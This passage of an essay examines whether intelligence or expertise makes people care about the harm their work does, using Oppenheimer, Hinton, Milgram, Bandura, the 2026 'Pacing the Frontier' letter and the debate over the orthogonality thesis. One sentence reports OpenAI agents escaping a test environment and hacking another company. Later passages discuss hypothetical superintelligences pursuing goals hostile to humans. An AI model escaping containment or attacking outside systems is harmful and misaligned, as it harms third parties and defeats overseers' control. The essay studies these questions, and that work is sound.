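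The correlation is probably even lower for narrow-domain ability. If skill at rocket design has a correlation of 0.5 with general intelligence, and is related to moral concern only through general intelligence, its correlation with concern is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In that case, 38 per cent of people with outstanding skill would care less than the average person, and 10 per cent would be more than one standard deviation below the mean.

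The top band of the Swedish test starts at an IQ of 126. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one in thirty of the men in that band would reach 145, though the bell curve is least reliable at the far end. Giving rose steadily all the way to that band, but the data do not show whether it keeps rising among the most intelligent men. The results so far are therefore compatible with the view that real concern appears only at exceptional levels of intelligence.

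### Concern about one's own work

None of these researchers measured whether people care about the effects of their own professional work. People mostly give to charity, vote and choose cars outside working hours, and the questionnaires ask about values or behaviour in general. Jonas, the invented pesticide chemist, could give to charity every month, vote in every election and drive an electric car. He would strengthen the Swedish correlation without caring any more about the people his pesticide poisons.

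Acting on moral concern at work can also require a much larger sacrifice than giving away $20. A chemist who takes a toxicology report seriously may have to abandon a promising molecule, quarrel with an employer or lose a career. More capable people might find this easier, because they can get another job, or harder, because the work they would give up is more interesting and more successful. We can't infer either from what they give to charity.

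To measure this kind of concern, researchers would need to study people of varying ability whose work has foreseeable effects on others. They would need to give everyone comparable information about the harm, run something like the tenfold test, and record who changed the design, asked for more tests or left. Until someone does this, the worked example has to rely on a correlation of 0.2 from Swedish tax records, and the true correlation for people's own work could be higher, zero or negative.

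## How expert work draws attention away from its consequences

People with an ordinary amount of concern for others can spend years on harmful work without letting the harm affect what they do. The earlier rule that a person goes ahead when the reasons for the work exceed the weighted harm (B > w × H) assumes that the person has all the harm in mind when deciding. A further factor *a*, between 0 and 1, allows for people who know about the harm but think about only part of it:

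B > *a* × w × H.

Marta, the invented pesticide chemist, has 100 units of reasons to continue, so she would stop if she weighed all 200 poisonings a year at one unit each. If she has only a twentieth of the poisonings in mind while planning her work, the harm counts as 10 units and she carries on, as the indifferent Jonas would. A colleague could tell the two apart by reminding them of the forecast, because only Marta would then stop.

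### The pull of the problem

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the best-known description of this pull at a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. The board wanted to know why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had signed a statement warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. He testified that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". When people see something technically sweet, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He thought this had happened with the atomic bomb.

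The bomb would have killed at least as many people in 1951 as in 1949. A workable design made those deaths more likely, so anyone who objected to them should have objected more strongly. But Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty when he testified, which gave him a motive to present his earlier opposition as technical. He could also have reasoned that a design that worked for the Americans would work for the Soviet Union. His testimony is good evidence that he recognised the pull of a workable design on his colleagues, but weaker evidence that it changed his own mind.

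Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, gave a similar reason for his work in 2015. He told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The exchange comes from Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, and is reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2015).

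"The Doomsday Invention", a 2015 New Yorker article, reports that Geoffrey Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Asked why he still did the research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He had just described the harm himself, so inattention doesn't explain his answer. The attraction of the problem was a large part of his reason for continuing. He also expected AI no sooner than 2070, which may have made the harm seem remote.

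Hinton's later actions serve as a rough tenfold test. He left Google in 2023, at 75, partly because of his age. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence. In an interview for The New Yorker's *It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". That is hard to reconcile with his 2015 remark, unless the risks he meant were of AI escaping human control and not of governments misusing it.

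Since then, Hinton has campaigned to persuade governments, companies and the public of the danger (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, 2025). In a documentary, he says he feels a duty to use his reputation for this cause (Știrile ProTV, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). The next month he told Booth that people might have been better off never developing the technology (*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026).

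Hinton changed course when he came to see the danger as greater and nearer, which a man indifferent to it would have had little reason to do. But he did so after making his discoveries, at an age when giving up a job was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 2015. Oppenheimer had described the same order, in which scientists argue about what to do with their work only after it has succeeded technically.

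Experiments confirm that people doing a demanding task can miss things in plain view, at least for a few minutes. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, the small lumps that may be cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Untrained volunteers did no better, so the search caused the misses, not expertise. Over a career, though, someone will usually point out what an expert has missed. The colleagues who gave Rotblat curiosity as their reason had seen the moral question and put it off.

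### Divided labour and "someone else would do it"

Large technical projects divide the work so finely that few people carry out the harmful step themselves. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the effect of such a division in his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory task. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers were not told. When they had to press the switch themselves, 26 out of 40 went on to the highest level. In another version, an actor pressed the switch while the volunteer did only a supporting task, and 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. In both versions, the volunteers were aware of what seemed to be happening to the man. Critics have since argued that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. That would make the exact figures less reliable,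 but it does not obviously explain the difference between the two versions.

Someone with a small part in a project can also reason that refusing would achieve nothing, because a replacement would do the job. This is sometimes true, but it depends partly on what the possible replacements decide. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were then negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. But nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's pressure.

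Let *q* be the chance that somebody else would do the work equally well and equally soon. By refusing, a person then prevents on average only (1 − *q*) of the harm. The same discount applies to the good that the work does for others, since the replacement would provide that too. It does not apply to what the worker personally gains, such as pay or the pleasure of solving the problem. If P is this private gain and S the benefit to others, the work goes ahead when

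P + (1 − *q*) × S > (1 − *q*) × w × H.

Suppose that Marta's pesticide does 100 units of good and 200 units of harm, and that there is a 90 per cent chance someone would replace her if she stopped. Continuing then adds 10 units of good and 20 of harm, so she should still stop. If her salary is worth 15 units to her, the comparison becomes 25 against 20, and she continues. If no one would replace her, it would be 115 against 200, and she would stop. Replaceability changes her decision only because of her salary. A scientist who discounts the harm because others would have done it anyway, but still counts the benefits as a reason for doing the work, has failed to discount the benefits in the same way.

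The argument is stronger when the replacement would do more harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal, so he might slow the work down by accepting. Williams used the case to criticise moral theories that consider only outcomes, because they leave out George's reasons for not wanting to make the weapons himself. Even so, George has a reason to accept that he would not have if the other candidate were equally reluctant.

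Brilliant people can seldom defend their work by saying that someone else would have done it anyway, because the rarer an ability is, the less likely that becomes. A government recruits an outstanding engineer because others would do the job less well or take longer, and in a war a year's delay can save many lives. The prediction that others will do the work can also be wrong, or go out of date, as the fear of a German bomb did during the Manhattan Project.

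Even when someone else would almost certainly do the work, being replaceable mainly reduces how much good a refusal would do. It does much less to reduce responsibility for the act. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his client had a second man waiting. Near-certain replacement is a fair reason to put less blame on people who have a minor and distant part in the harm and would lose their livelihood by refusing, but it is mostly an excuse for someone who is well paid and could easily find other work.

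### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without giving up their moral standards. He argued that people usually restrain themselves because they expect to feel guilty, but can switch off this guilt for particular acts. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it.

Fritz Sander was a senior engineer at Topf and Sons, the firm that built the crematorium ovens at Auschwitz. When Soviet officers questioned him in 1946, he said that he had considered it his duty to use his expertise to help Germany win the war. He compared himself to a wartime engineer who builds aircraft, which also kill people. His appeal to duty made the work seem to serve a worthy purpose, and the comparison made it look like ordinary war production.

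| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Gives the work a worthy purpose | Haber argued that gas would shorten the war |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | Companies sold leaded petrol as "Ethyl" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something more acceptable | Sander compared ovens with aircraft |
| Displacement of responsibility | Leaves the judgement to superiors | Fieser left it to elected leaders |
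| Diffusion of responsibility | Shares the blame with a group | A member of a large team points to everyone else's part |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Avoids finding out, or plays down the harm | Midgley's company sold its additive before testing it on the public's behalf |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than people | Staff of Unit 731 called their prisoners "logs" |
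| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims | Midgley blamed the poisoned workers' carelessness |

Bandura tested two of the mechanisms with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975. They asked students to punish groups for poor decisions with electric shocks, which were again fake. Some students believed they alone set the shock level for one person, while others believed their choice would be averaged with those of two fellow supervisors. Students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, and when they had heard the group described as animalistic rather than as perceptive and understanding. Because the researchers assigned the students to these conditions, differences in character are unlikely to explain the results.

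Bandura's list can't be used to tell an excuse from a good reason. Some wars are just, some weapons are less cruel than others, and elected leaders do have a right to decide many questions. It helps to check, as with Marta and the famine, whether the work continues unchanged once the justification no longer holds.

Moral disengagement is also different from indifference. A person who did not care about the victims would feel no guilt and need no euphemisms. Someone who calls prisoners "logs" may be dealing with a concern that would otherwise interfere with the work. After years of practice the concern may be gone, and nobody can reliably tell from conduct alone when that happens.

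### Selection and training

A profession might attract people who care less about others, or its training might teach people to care less at work. The sociologist Erin Cech examined training in her 2014 study *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* She followed 326 engineering students at four American colleges and asked how much they valued professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their education. Students who thought their programme emphasised these things tended to value them more.

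Cech blames three common beliefs that engineers are taught: that political and social questions fall outside "real" engineering, that technical skills matter more than social ones, and that existing inequalities reflect merit. Engineers can hold these beliefs without feeling contempt for anyone. A student who spends four years on problems that don't mention users may simply learn that users are a subject for students in other fields.

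Her study does not show how much of the decline studying engineering caused, because students in other subjects might have changed in the same way. It also covered only four colleges, and survey answers do not show what graduates later do at work.

Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney found a more mixed pattern in *Changes in the Social Responsibility Attitudes of Engineering Students Over Time* (2016). They surveyed mechanical, civil and environmental engineering students at five institutions between 2012 and 2014. The students' sense of social responsibility did not change significantly in 57 per cent of cases, fell in 23 per cent and rose in 20 per cent. Those whose scores fell had started with higher ones, which would be expected even if training had no effect, because unusually high scores tend to be partly luck and to fall on a retest. Bielefeldt and Canney covered a shorter period than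 Cech and asked different questions, so the two results can both be right. Together they make a large and general decline unlikely.

The usual reference on selection is the psychologist Gregory Feist's 1998 meta-analysis of personality in scientific and artistic creativity. He compared scientists with other people, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. Creative people were generally more open to new experience, self-confident, ambitious, dominant, hostile and impulsive, and less conventional and less conscientious.

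Hostility is weak evidence of indifference to the effects of one's work. A physicist can be rude to every rival in his field and still worry about fallout. Conscientiousness in these studies covers traits such as orderliness and reliability, not moral conscience. The results may also reflect how scientists are rewarded, since dominant people will look creative in a field that gives its prizes to those who fight for their ideas. The results do little to change the evidence that ability and concern are weakly linked in the general population.

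### What papers leave out

Researchers learn what matters in their field largely from the papers that others admire. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Only 15 per cent explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its possible negative effects. The papers mostly justified the work by its performance, generality, efficiency and novelty.

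An author who leaves out the harms may still have thought about them. A proof about how fast an algorithm converges does no obvious harm, and pages are limited. But when the most admired papers almost never discuss harms, students learn that the subject is optional, and reviewers who never see it discussed don't notice when it is missing. This can lower *a* for a whole field without changing anybody's values.

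NeurIPS tried to change the norm in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement. A year later, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues studied the 2020 statements and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The papers that Birhane and colleagues read predate the rule, so the figure of 1 per cent should not be taken to describe the field today. A compulsory statement is also weaker evidence of its author's concern than a voluntary one, since someone indifferent to the harm could write it quickly.

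### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people who build AI do speak about its dangers. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI systems might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

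The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that experts explain that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which slowing down is the cooperative choice.

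Several signatories' comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, as copied by akrolsmir (2026), show that they had the harm clearly in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no individual actor is willing to leave. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Others were much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace dangerous, but wanted the option to slow down. Inattention is a poor explanation of why these people, at least, keep working.

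The signatories' request helps distinguish a real dilemma from an excuse. Someone who mentions the competition only to justify carrying on has no reason to want an agreement that would bind everyone, because it would remove the justification. The signatories asked for the means of making such an agreement. They also said that greater danger might call for slower work, which in effect answers part of the tenfold test in advance. This is evidence that many of them give the harm real weight.

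The letter is fairly weak evidence, because most signatories risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees were not defying them. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected signing to harm them. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier group of current and former employees who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The signatures of employees who opposed looser limits on military use are stronger evidence, because those employees were asking their companies to turn down work.

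The number of signatures is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post, quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed. The other employees were not necessarily indifferent, since some may never have seen the letter or may have thought government involvement dangerous. The totals also include people who do no research.

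Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, criticised the letter as too soft. He said that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed in this way about a bridge would close it at once. His comparison is fair about the size of the danger, but the engineers can close the bridge, while a single researcher who resigns from a company of thousands will probably be replaced. Someone who gives the harm full weight could therefore stay for the salary, for the interest of the work, or to make the systems safer from inside, as many of the signatories are employed to do.

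The companies have less of an excuse than their employees. After OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced it to pause training, according to Axios. A company can evidently slow down alone for a while when its leaders are frightened enough. In November 2026, Hinton said that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk understand the risks, do not care and would "rather have the money", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He was accusing them of indifference in the sense defined earlier, but he offered this as his belief. A temporary pause after a public embarrassment doesn't show whether he is right, because OpenAI would also have needed to pause to protect itself.

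Geoff Penington, who signed the letter while working at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder. He evidently still found the problem attractive, even though he was concerned about the harm. If governments build the tools that he and the other signatories asked for, how they act when someone proposes using those tools will be much better evidence of their concern than the letter.

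## Whether understanding morality is enough to make one care

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and he went on with his research. Anyone who believes that high enough ability ensures concern has to explain what he lacked. Perhaps he did not fully understand what was wrong with contributing to such harm, or perhaps a greater mind would have acted on what he understood. Put in general terms, this defence of the guarantee claim has three premises:

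1. Knowledge: a sufficiently intelligent agent comes to know what is morally right.
2. Motivation: an agent that knows what is right is motivated to do it.
3. Priority: this motivation prevails over the agent's other goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to three assumptions: that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that learning it compels the agent to act on it. If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent does what is right, and since morality presumably requires some regard for other people, it will not be indifferent to them. Häggström doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. Someone who thought each was 70 per cent likely, independently of the others, should give a 34 per cent chance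 to all three being true.

### Whether intelligence brings moral knowledge

Moral competence is the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements. It probably draws on general intelligence, because someone who follows arguments quickly will also follow arguments about promises and fairness. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, extend this to machines. Researchers usually define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Humans can reach ethical insights by reflecting, so Müller and Cannon expect such an intellect could too.

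According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a capable machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. But psychopathy is only very weakly related to intelligence in the general population, and Railton does not claim that the two kinds of learning are impossible to separate.

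These arguments concern general intelligence. They give no reason to expect moral knowledge from someone gifted in function theory, since a person can spend a lifetime proving theorems about complex functions without thinking about what people owe each other.

Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to whatever aim a person has. It is admirable if the aim is noble and mere villainy if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness, but also a correct view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thought nobody could have this view without a good character, because vice distorts it. He also observed that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, since practical wisdom deals with particular situations and takes experience.

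What Aristotle calls cleverness is close to what Bostrom and Armstrong mean by intelligence. A clever person need not know what is right, so the knowledge premise fails for cleverness. The premise holds for practical wisdom, but only because a person must already be good to have it. A sufficiently wise chemist would then care about the people her compounds may harm, but this would not help an employer predict whether a brilliant chemist does.

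The knowledge premise also assumes that there are moral truths to know. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who warn about such machines say it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that it could certainly consider the idea, but that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" can only mean "better by the standard of the agent's own goal", a machine that cares only about Go is correct to reject the claim about promises.

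One could instead define "better" independently of the machine's goal, for example as "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments". The machine could then see that killing everyone is worse, but it would still need a reason to care about the commandments.

People who don't believe in objective moral truths can still hate cruelty and care deeply about others. Häggström is highly sceptical of such truths, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. If there are no moral truths to discover, however, this concern comes from what a person already values, and more intelligence would not give it to someone who lacked it.

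Full moral knowledge might not make an agent gentle. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, considers what would follow if the true morality required maximising pleasure. A superintelligent machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way. Such a machine is not indifferent, since it gives weight to everyone's pleasure, but it is not what people hope for when they expect more capable machines to be more benign.

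### Whether reason can move people by itself

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two courses. Pleasures and pains, like objects, seem larger when they are near, and he says that people who claim they knew better but gave in to pleasure have misjudged their size. Suppose that another hour of drinking brings 10 units of pleasure and a hangover of 15 units of pain, which feels like only 5 the night before. A drinker who stays has mismeasured the pain, and would go home if he were better at measuring.

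Socrates' argument concerns what is good for the person who chooses. Jonas, the invented chemist who makes a pesticide because he enjoys the synthesis, will never feel the farm workers' pain, so measuring it accurately gives him no self-interested reason to stop. In other dialogues Socrates argues that wrongdoers damage their own souls, which would give Jonas such a reason, but being good at measuring pleasures and pains would not lead him to accept that separate claim.

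Immanuel Kant tried to derive moral duties from reason alone. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't borrow money this way. He can succeed only by making an exception of himself, and Kant thought any rational being could recognise this as wrong, whatever it wanted.

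Müller and Cannon read Kant as holding that more rational or intelligent beings have better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it. But Kant opens the Groundwork by saying that intelligence and self-control can be extremely harmful without a good will, and that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. He believed that people commonly know their duty and still make exceptions for themselves. He therefore supports the view that reason can move people, but not that clever people will do what reason requires.

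The American philosopher Alan Gewirth attempted a stricter proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Armstrong mentions that one researcher, A. Kornai, has taken it as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. In outline, Gewirth asks each agent to reason as follows:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
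3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
4. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

Gewirth argues that anyone who rejects his conclusion contradicts himself. The weak step in his argument is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and tries hard to keep it, but she does not think her opponent would be wrong to capture it. Similarly, an indifferent engineer could defend his own freedom by every available means without claiming that anyone had a duty to respect it. He could then ignore other people's freedom without contradiction. Even if Gewirth did show the engineer to be inconsistent, the engineer might not mind, since people often tolerate inconsistencies that do them no harm.

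David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Reason discovers facts, such as what causes what, but people act on a fact only if it affects something they want. A villager who hears that a dam is about to burst goes uphill because she wants to live. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He didn't expect people to have that preference, because he thought they naturally sympathise with one another. He believed concern for others comes from this sympathy, so a person who lacked it could not gain that concern by reasoning well.

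The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom notes that Hume's theory, which implies that moral beliefs cannot produce motives by themselves, would support this thesis. But he does not think the thesis depends on Hume, because even if moral beliefs had some power to motivate an intelligent agent, its other desires could be strong enough to outweigh them.

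### The amoralist

Moral internalism is the view that motivation is part of moral judgement. On the strong version that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists reject this, usually by appealing to the amoralist, an imagined person who judges an act wrong but does not care.

Suppose Jonas takes a course in moral philosophy. He writes the best essay in the class on why nobody should poison farm workers for the sake of an elegant synthesis, then goes back to the laboratory and makes more pesticide. An externalist would say that he knows he is doing wrong and doesn't care. A strong internalist would say that because he doesn't care, he cannot sincerely believe he is doing wrong. On this view, he may be using "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, or he may not really have grasped the concept.

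Jonas poisons the workers on either description. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about when someone counts as making a moral judgement, not a prediction that intelligent people will come to care. If sincere judgement requires motivation, the motivation premise holds, but the knowledge premise becomes doubtful, because an intelligent person may never make sincere moral judgements. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it was not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

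Even a vivid sense of a victim's pain does not ensure concern, since a torturer who enjoys his work can have one. This is a problem for a defender who might insist that Jonas lacks a real piece of understanding, such as a vivid sense of what poisoning is like for the workers, although people who do harm from a distance may well lack it.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates people only if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. An intelligent agent might not be psychologically normal. A defender could argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent must at least be practically rational. But if practical rationality is only being good at achieving one's goals, Jonas already has it. If it means responding properly to moral reasons, the defender has assumed what he set out to prove.

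Philosophers are divided on these questions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true share lower. Few specialists therefore accept both of the views on which this version of the guarantee depends, though their opinions don't settle which view is correct.

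### Whether ethics professors behave better

If moral knowledge motivates people, ethics professors might be expected to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared them with other philosophers, and sometimes with professors in other fields, on 18 measures. They observed behavior directly where they could, for example by counting the people at conferences who talked during lectures or left cups behind.

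In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) describe several of these studies in more detail. In one, they searched the catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for 275 fairly obscure philosophy books, which mostly specialists would borrow. In another, they matched professors' names with voting records in five American states. They also sent 3,109 emails that seemed to come from students and recorded who replied.

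Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other fields 58 per cent. These differences are small enough to be chance. All three groups voted about 1.1 times a year. Among books off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures, weighting them equally. On average, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

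Most of these measures test moral knowledge poorly, because everybody knows to return library books. Eating meat is a better test, since ethicists have studied it and often reach a different answer from other people. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about their opinions and behaviour.

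| Group | Called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad | Ate such meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

These figures allow a rough test of how far moral judgement governs conduct. Suppose that everyone who called eating meat bad avoided it at that meal. In other fields, the 45 per cent who ate meat would then all be among the 81 per cent who did not call it bad, so 56 per cent of that group ate meat. If the same proportion held among philosophers who did not call it bad, 31 per cent of the non-ethicists and 22 per cent of the ethicists would have eaten meat. The non-ethicists reported close to 31 per cent, but the ethicists reported 37 per cent, well above 22. Many ethicists therefore seem to hold a stricter opinion than they live by, though people who think it bad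 to eat meat regularly can eat it occasionally without contradicting themselves.

Twenty-seven per cent of ethicists said they ate no meat, against 20 per cent of other philosophers. But Rust and Schwitzgebel found that the professors' accounts of a typical week did not fit their accounts of the previous evening, and suspected them of fudging their answers. In another result that favours moral study, 3 per cent of people at sessions on environmental ethics left litter, against 12 per cent elsewhere. But that 3 per cent was only two people out of 67, and tidy people may be more attracted to the subject.

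Rust and Schwitzgebel offer five explanations for their results and decline to choose between them. One is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly act on intuition and reason afterwards to defend what they did. Another is that some people take up ethics because their moral feelings are weak, and studying it brings them up to the average. A third is that reasoning might do as much harm as good, since a philosopher who can argue for voting in a minor election can also argue for not returning a library book.

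The studies are good evidence that moral expertise makes no large difference to professors' everyday conduct. They are weaker evidence about serious professional harm, which Schwitzgebel and Rust could not measure. Still, if years of studying ethics don't noticeably change how people treat library books and students' emails, it would be rash to rely on moral understanding to stop a scientist from finishing a harmful project he loves.

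### Whether an intelligent agent would replace a bad goal

People who are motivated by their moral judgements may still be motivated more strongly by something else. In the notation used for Marta and Jonas, strong internalism implies at most that someone who judges a harm to be wrong gives it a weight w above zero, but the priority premise requires that w × H exceed B whenever the work ought to stop. A chemist can feel reluctant and still keep her job because the salary matters more to her.

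Müller and Cannon suggest how intelligence might close the gap between understanding morality and caring about it. An intelligent agent can step back from a task and ask whether its goal makes sense. An adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something else matters more. Those who fear superintelligence assume that a game-playing machine could step back far enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why the same machine could not also ask whether winning matters.

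Dung replies that the machine could ask this question but would usually have no reason to change its goal. It needs some standard for judging the alternatives, and the standard it has is its present goal. His example is a football player whose goal is for his team to win. If the player's goal changed, he might join the other side, which would make his original team less likely to win (Dung).

Suppose a player's team has a 60 per cent chance of winning if he plays for it and a 45 per cent chance if he plays for its opponents. A hypnotist offers to make him support the opponents instead. His present goal is for his team to win, so he refuses, because accepting would lower its chance by 15 percentage points. He may know that after the hypnosis he would be delighted to see the opponents win, but his own delight is not part of his goal. If he only wanted to feel like a winner, he might accept,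 because the hypnotist could make him support whichever team was stronger.

A moral argument can be like the hypnotist's offer. A philosopher might explain to the player that he ought to care less about winning and more about the opponents he injures. The player could understand every step and still see that accepting the conclusion would make his team less likely to win.

In exceptional cases, changing a goal serves the old goal. Häggström imagines a powerful machine that captures a paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. If the paperclip-maker refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying results in more paperclips, so the paperclip-maker rewrites its goal because of the threat and the bribe, not because of the moral merits of ecosystems.

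Dung assumes that something can motivate an agent only if it serves a goal the agent already has. Kant would have denied this, so Dung's reply does not prove that moral reasons cannot move anyone. Häggström's own defence has a similar weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip-maker could not see that another goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so could never have wanted only paperclips, and must have wanted something like "paperclips until I find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

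Müller and Cannon can also appeal to experience, since people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This seems too narrow, because hunger strikers have died for political causes, and it is hard to explain those causes as a means of getting food.

A better explanation is that people want many things, so they can judge one goal by the standard of another without needing a standard outside everything they care about. Once Rotblat no longer feared a German bomb, he could act on his older belief that scientists should not make such weapons.

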